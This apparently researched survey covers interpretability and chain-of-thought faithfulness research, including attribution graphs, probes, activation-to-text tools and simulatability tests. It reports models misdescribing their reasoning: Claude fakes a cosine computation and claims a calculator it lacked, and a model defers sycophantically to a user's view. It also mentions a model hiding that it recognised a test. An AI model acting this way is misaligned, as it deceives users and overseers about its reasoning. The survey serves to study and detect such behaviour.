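An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model took to produce one token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Because single neurons in the model often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network to imitate them using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. Each graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how strongly each one promoted or suppressed the others and the final token. The researchers then cut the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

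The graph describes an imitation of Claude, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph had one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Shortcuts like the direct path are common, according to the survey *Opening the Black Box* by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026).

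### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

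When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The part about 6 and 9 is close to the truth, since one path looks up the last digit of that sum. But the graph contains no carried 1, because the model uses the rough estimate instead.

The difference matters for predicting the model's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 would answer 85, whereas a model that estimated 101 instead of 92 would answer 105.

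Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so it is closer to a shopper's account of choosing stockings than to a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to imitate people's written explanations of addition.

The researchers found that the last-digit feature was also active when Claude completed the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

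### Working backwards from 4

In another problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8, and multiplying by 5 then produced the user's answer. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.)

In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's suggested answer, 4, and from the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find an intermediate result that would lead to 4. When the researchers inhibited the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one.

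Lindsey and colleagues used two other prompts to interpret this result. When the task involved the square root of 0.64, the graph included a step for the square root of 64, and Claude kept to the right answer whatever the user suggested. When Claude had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, though the team couldn't rule out that its method had missed one.

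A cue test could have shown that the suggested answer affected the model's response. The graph also shows how, which identifies the false line in the stated reasoning. The model presents a number as a calculated cosine, but it got that number by dividing the user's answer by 5. The graph doesn't explain why the model used the suggestion. That would require tracing attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, and the graphs treat attention as given.

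Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They also chose the cosine problem with a clear guess about what they would find. So the method can show that a particular step misdescribes the computation, but not how often this happens. The absence of a path from a graph is also much weaker evidence than the presence of one that holds up in an experiment on the model.

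### Answers that the model has before the text gives them

Probes give less detail than graphs but are much easier to apply to thousands of texts. The probe in the grading experiments tested for invalid solutions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would eventually choose, using the activations from any opening part of its chain of thought. Ordinary probes, which use one token at a time, did little better than chance. The successful ones learned which tokens to give the most weight.

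The researchers compared the probes with two other methods. In one, they cut the text short and made the model answer immediately. In the other, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified which answer, if any, the text so far had settled on. They used fairly easy exam questions from MMLU, many of which need only recall, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the text, while the monitor often couldn't identify an answer until much later. On the hard questions, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. The table shows the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy and the other method's accuracy rose over the text. Zero means they rose at the same rate.

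| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but only moderate for gpt-oss-120b. Size also mattered on the easy questions, where the probe could read the full R1 model's answer almost immediately but could at first detect almost nothing in a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

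One easy question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but that probability didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

That word may be too strong for some of these cases. The probe learned to predict the final answer, and it could do so by recognising which option a model tends to end up with, even if the model has not settled on it. This is less likely because the model could already give the answer when interrupted and forced to choose. But a model that is 90% confident may still have reason to check, just as a person who is fairly sure of an answer may still go through the alternatives. The experiment is good evidence that the text omits the model's early confidence,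 but weaker evidence that the steps the model does write are false.

The researchers also used the probe to study places where the text changes direction, such as a reconsideration or a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to easy questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses had 0.020 such changes per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Boppana and colleagues take this to mean that the changes reflect real uncertainty. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the changes appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, but this doesn't fit the consistently confident responses, where the rate was nearly half that of the rest.

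Some changes of mind look real. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code prints, it first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 its reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed together. Across many responses, the timing was less consistent. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after the probe shifted on easy questions, while gpt-oss-120b tended to reconsider before it shifted, and the pattern depended on how the researchers defined a shift. The results therefore don't settle whether a written reconsideration reports a change that has already happened or helps cause it.

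If the model already has its answer, the rest of the text should be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On the easy questions, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

### Removing a step from the weights

If the line "So c = 13" is deleted from a model's written reasoning, the model can work out 13 again. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Martin Tutek and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the model's parameters. They took a step the model had written, trained the model further to erase the information in that step, and checked whether its answer changed. If it did, the answer presumably depended on what the step stated. Erasing the information in key steps often changed the answer.

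The method works well for steps that state a fact the model has memorised, such as that a violin is an instrument. It works less well for a step like "So c = 13", because the model may calculate that number from the question instead of retrieving it. The researchers could erase Pythagoras' theorem, but a wrong answer afterwards would show only that the answer depends on the theorem, not that the model used it at the step where the written reasoning does.

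Unlearning may also fail to remove anything. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Erasing one reasoning step is a much smaller change, but it may fail in the same way, so a model whose answer stays the same may still be using the fact. If the answer changes, the training may have damaged something else, so researchers have to check that the model still answers unrelated questions as before.

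### Translating activations into words

Probes and unlearning require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A newer group of methods turns activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

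Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that reconstruction is necessary because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

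A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, produces single words. For the activations h of one token at layer ℓ, it calculates

$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The matrix J estimates how a small change in the activations at that layer changes the final layer's activations, for the current token and later ones. The estimate is an average over a large amount of ordinary text. W turns final-layer activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the other two operations rescale the numbers and convert them into probabilities. The result is a list of words that the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later.

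### A detector for unfaithful text

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues used this lens to build a detector called VERITAS, described in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They divided each chain of thought into five equal parts and, for each part and layer, averaged the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. They did this for pairs of chains about the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and calculated the average difference between the two. They then used the lens to find the words that best matched this difference, including "text", "provided" and "assess".

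For each new text, the detector measures how strongly the text's activations match these words, in which layers and parts of the text they match, and how the match changes from one layer or part to the next. A simple classifier then labels the text based on these measurements.

The labels came from two collections. BonaFide has 1,016 texts whose final answer followed a misleading hint. A text counts as faithful if it acknowledges that the answer relied on the hint, and 87.5% don't. FaithCoT-Bench has 1,304 texts on algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Expert annotators labelled them over several rounds.

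The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. A detector that labeled every text unfaithful would score 50%. The FaithCoT-Bench figures are averages over its four subjects. Qwen and Llama are the models whose activations the researchers read. "Answer tracing" follows the probability of the answer as the text proceeds.

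| Method | BonaFide, Qwen (%) | BonaFide, Llama (%) | FaithCoT, Qwen (%) | FaithCoT, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 85.2 | 88.4 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| Better of two ordinary probes | 81.9 | 78.9 | 59.2 | 62.1 |
| Answer tracing | 63.1 | 63.2 | 66.1 | 60.6 |
| Forced early answer | 53.7 | 52.2 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Language model reading the text | 58.1 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 52.1 |

VERITAS did best in every column, although Wang and colleagues picked its best-scoring combination of measurements, which probably inflates its results a little. A detector trained on one FaithCoT subject and applied unchanged to another kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy, which left it at roughly 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

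The bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues mostly recorded activations from models that hadn't written the texts. They fed the finished texts to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of them. For those texts, the detector can't compare the writing with the computation that produced it, and it may have learned what unfaithful texts tend to look like.

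Assigning the labels doesn't require access to the model's internals either. A careful reader can usually see whether a BonaFide text acknowledges the hint. The language models that did so badly at this had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered without a chain of thought, so a strong reasoning model would have been a fairer comparison. Experts assigned the FaithCoT labels by judging whether a text describes the real causes of an answer, which Jacovi and Goldberg think people can't do. The results are therefore decent evidence that activations help a small model sort texts as the annotators did, but little evidence that VERITAS detects a mismatch between a text and the original computation.

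### Readouts need testing too

A description of an activation is itself an explanation, so it can be plausible without being faithful. This can easily happen with natural language autoencoders, whose training starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements, the finished autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

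Its statements were useful only to the system that decoded them, like the numbers from the Catalan program that adds 10 to everything. The normal version may be right more often, but its descriptions sound sensible partly because it started from sensible guesses. A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the descriptions are true. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where people can try these tools, warns that they can make things up.

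The other methods have similar weaknesses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the Jacobian lens averages over some very noisy positions that corrupt the result, and offer an improved version that mostly discards them. VERITAS used the original. Attribution graphs describe an imitation of the model, and some of the agreement between the graph and the model can be automatic. When Lindsey and colleagues alter a feature, they fix the activations up to a certain layer, so the effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore put the most weight on changes in what the model writes.

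Even in that test, forcing activations to unusual values may make the model compute its answer in a way it normally wouldn't. A readout is more credible if it correctly predicts the effect of a change that wasn't used to build it, as when replacing Texas with California inside the model made it answer "Sacramento". It is also more credible if a different kind of method gives the same result, since the two are less likely to share an error.

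Partly because of these difficulties, Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December 2026 that it was shifting from trying to fully explain how networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more optimistic about complete accounts, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models.

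Lindsey also says the work is urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors based on activation-to-text tools for its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

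## Testing whether readers can predict the system from its explanation

People who rely on an AI system usually care more about what it will do next than about its activations. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps readers predict this without looking inside the model. They show a reader the explanation, change the question, and compare the reader's prediction with the system's new answer. An explanation's *counterfactual simulatability* is how well it helps readers make these predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from forward simulation, in which the reader predicts the answer to the question the explanation addresses. Forward simulation can be too easy, since an explanation ending in "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" already contains the answer.

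### Scoring the predictions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it followed the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believes this explanation will expect the same choice when the men and women change places, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve, killing the men.

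The basic measure is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of altered questions. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a reader gets ten altered dilemmas with equal numbers on both sides, and that the model goes straight on in six and swerves in four, always to spare women. Readers who trust the stated principle predict "straight on" every time and score 6/10. Readers who saw only the original answer might suspect that the model favours women and score 8/10. Mayne and colleagues express the effect of an explanation as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

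$$\frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}} = \frac{0.6-0.8}{1-0.8} = -1$$

An explanation stating that the system spares women would score 1 because it would let readers get all ten predictions right, while an explanation that made no difference would score 0.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them built from records of patients, employees or bank customers. The questions in each pair usually differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age. Five language models acted as readers. On average, each of the 18 models' explanations helped the readers predict that model, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. But for roughly 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly.

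The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Readers predicted slightly better from the original model's own explanations, by 0.02 to 0.04 on the same scale, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some self-knowledge. The replacements still produced about nine tenths of the benefit. The models that wrote them may have identified the reasons correctly, since models trained on similar text may weigh symptoms in similar ways. But they had no access to the computation they were explaining, so most of the score doesn't depend on a model reporting its own reasons.

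A text can let readers predict a system's answers perfectly without explaining them. For example, a system might say of right triangles, "I answer 30 for legs of 5 and 12, and 40 for legs of 8 and 15." A reader could then predict both answers without knowing why the system gives them.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used the same kind of test on readouts of activations, starting from odd behaviour in real conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of the code `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the names had apparently caused the mistake.

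Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, than when it read the conversation alone. The autoencoders' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the thing that had changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered. The researchers didn't let the predictor alter activations, so the result isn't evidence against patching.

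### Training on the reader's predictions

A reader's success can also serve as a training signal. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had gpt-oss-120b answer each question twice, once with a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and once without it. A second model, the simulator, read the chain of thought written with the cue and predicted the answer gpt-oss-120b gave without it. If the prediction was wrong, gpt-oss-120b rewrote its chain of thought to state the cue's effect, trying up to ten times to get a correct prediction. Training then made the rewritten text more likely and the original less likely. The simulator is also misled when the text credits a cue that had no effect, so the model can't do well by mentioning every cue.

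In one test question, a user has eaten a donut that their husband was saving for the morning, and asks whether this was wrong. As a cue, the user says they think the answer is no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but justified answering "no" by saying the matter was minor. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer "yes", added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no".

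For sentence pairs like the one about the violinist, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. These figures come from 2,000 test questions and five training runs. The main reported gain was 35 points on a score that combines detections and false alarms.

The improvement did not extend to every kind of cue or question. When Hase and Potts trained a Qwen3 model on cues *against* an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. When they trained on ordinary related questions, for example with "most" changed to "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and not at all on general exam questions. Training on cues did not help with related questions, or vice versa.

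Karvonen and colleagues take the contrast between 35 points and 2 as a sign that tests with planted cues may overstate progress. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given change to the prompt would alter their behaviour. This skill did carry over to planted cues and to prompts from a new source. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. This is harder because the model has to find the cause itself instead of judging a suggested one.

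### Changing the text or changing the behaviour

The model in the donut example kept deferring to the user, and only its explanation of the answer changed. Training could instead have taught it to ignore the user's opinion. *Position*, a proposal from August 2026, covers both possibilities. It argues that developers should train models on how their answers to related questions fit together, not just on one answer at a time. For a chain of thought, training would raise the average of a score that is 0 if the stated reasoning accounts for the answers to both the original and the altered question, and −1 if it doesn't.

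In the invented example, the car model breaks its stated principle in four of ten dilemmas, so it averages −0.4. It can reach 0 by changing its explanation to include that it spares women, which the proposal calls self-description, or by going straight on every time, which the proposal calls self-alignment. Only self-description shows a reader how the model was already making its decisions.

Hase and Potts tested whether predictions improved because the model's explanations had become more useful or because its answers had become easier to predict. They gave another simulator the model's answer without its chain of thought. In the tests with cues, this simulator did no better after training, so the improvement came from the chain of thought. In the tests with ordinary related questions, it improved on two of the four datasets. On those two, the model's answers had become easier to predict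 and its explanations had not become more useful.

Neither kind of change necessarily makes the reasoning more valid. A model that finds the hypotenuse by adding the legs, and says so, is consistent but wrong. Suppose it states this rule but sometimes answers 13 for legs of 5 and 12 because it remembers the answer. Training it to follow its stated rule would then teach it to stop giving the right answer. If it stated Pythagoras' theorem but sometimes added the legs, the same training would correct it. Whether validity improves depends on whether the stated rule is a good one, which can't be determined from consistency alone.

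*Position* warns that a model might avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to be useful, so it recommends keeping the ordinary training for helpfulness. It also warns that people judging whether explanations fit behaviour may reward ones that merely sound plausible. The paper argues for its proposed training but doesn't test it.

### One model's explanation in another model's hands

An explanation might also lead other models to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh tested this in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (January 2026) by replacing one reasoning model's chain of thought with another's. They used five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and two sets of 100 questions. In one set, the models had to do medical calculations. In the other, they had to identify the instruction that connects five pairs of inputs and outputs. Before each replacement,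 a separate model removed any explicit statement of the answer from the chain of thought.

Pairs of models agreed on 25% of the medical calculations when given no reasoning text, and on up to 66% when both were given the same text. On the other set, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. The highest figures came from texts that two models wrote together, one short passage at a time, with a third model choosing the passage it rated most probable.

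Some of this agreement was on wrong answers. gpt-oss-20b got 45% of the medical calculations right with no reasoning text, but only 24% when given reasoning text from the smallest model. Pal and colleagues also trained another small model with an outcome reward. When other models received its text, their agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

Agreement among models that read an explanation shows that the text affects them. The text is informative if it leads them to right answers for good reasons, and merely persuasive if it leads them just as easily to wrong ones. Either kind of text may be unfaithful, because the readers can't see how the model that wrote it reached its answer. Suppose a teacher's remark led a model to write "c = 15" so that the perimeter would come to 32. Other models that follow the text may all answer 32 without seeing the remark, so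 their agreement won't show that the text omits the real cause. Conversely, "this looked like a triangle I had seen before" might be a faithful explanation that doesn't help any other model.

Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also rated some of the texts and tended to prefer those that produced more agreement. But the comparison covered only four methods of producing the texts, and the raters judged how clear the texts seemed without using them for anything.

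### What human readers get from the text

People may not use explanations as well as language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose about two percentage points from 61.4%. That is some 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though some of that may come from considering the same question twice. One participant abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer to the altered question.

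When language models did the same task for three explained models, the weaker reader gained about 30 points and the stronger one about 15. They could decline to predict, so they may have gained partly by declining less often. They also matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so these results may not hold for human readers.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning depend on which earlier ones. They took chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B for 15 school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they picked which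 of four sentences would change a given later sentence if removed.

They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. More time didn't help, and neither did a scientific background. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right in only 40%. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9% for Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing and suggests that people's expectations actively misled them. (Language models, too, did badly at picking out the steps that changed an answer's chances.)

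In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model started on something else. Deleting the earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read them in the problem. That sentence is a natural choice, and a reader who picked it had correctly identified what supports the claim, though not what would change the model's next sentence. So Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people can't foresee the effect of deleting a sentence, and weaker evidence that they misunderstand the argument.

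Finding mistakes is a different task from predicting the system, and people can do it fairly well, as the adults who graded flawed solutions showed. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) examined how much the format matters. They had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in six formats and planted one error each in 42 of the resulting texts. Fifty participants recruited in university classes each looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats. A false alarm means reporting an error in a correct text.

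| Format | Preferred overall (%) | False alarms (%) | Errors located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 | 12.5 | 60.0 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 | 7.7 | 95.5 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0 | 12.5 | 73.2 |
| Plan, then solution | 26 | 19.2 | 57.1 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22 | 20.8 | 90.5 |
| General template, then filled in | 14 | 17.4 | 52.2 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats although plain reasoning helps them more. The preference is slight, at 13 people (26%) to 11 (22%). False alarms are also few, with rates that match 2 out of 26 for plain reasoning and 5 out of 26 for the plan. The difference in locating errors is much larger, apparently 21 of 22 for plain reasoning and 12 of 21 for the plan. Some of this difference may come from wording and length, which varied along with the format.

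Participants judged the formats more accurately when the question was more specific. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, 13 participants chose the series of smaller problems, 10 chose plain reasoning, and 5 chose the plan. People had in fact located the most errors in the series of smaller problems and plain reasoning.
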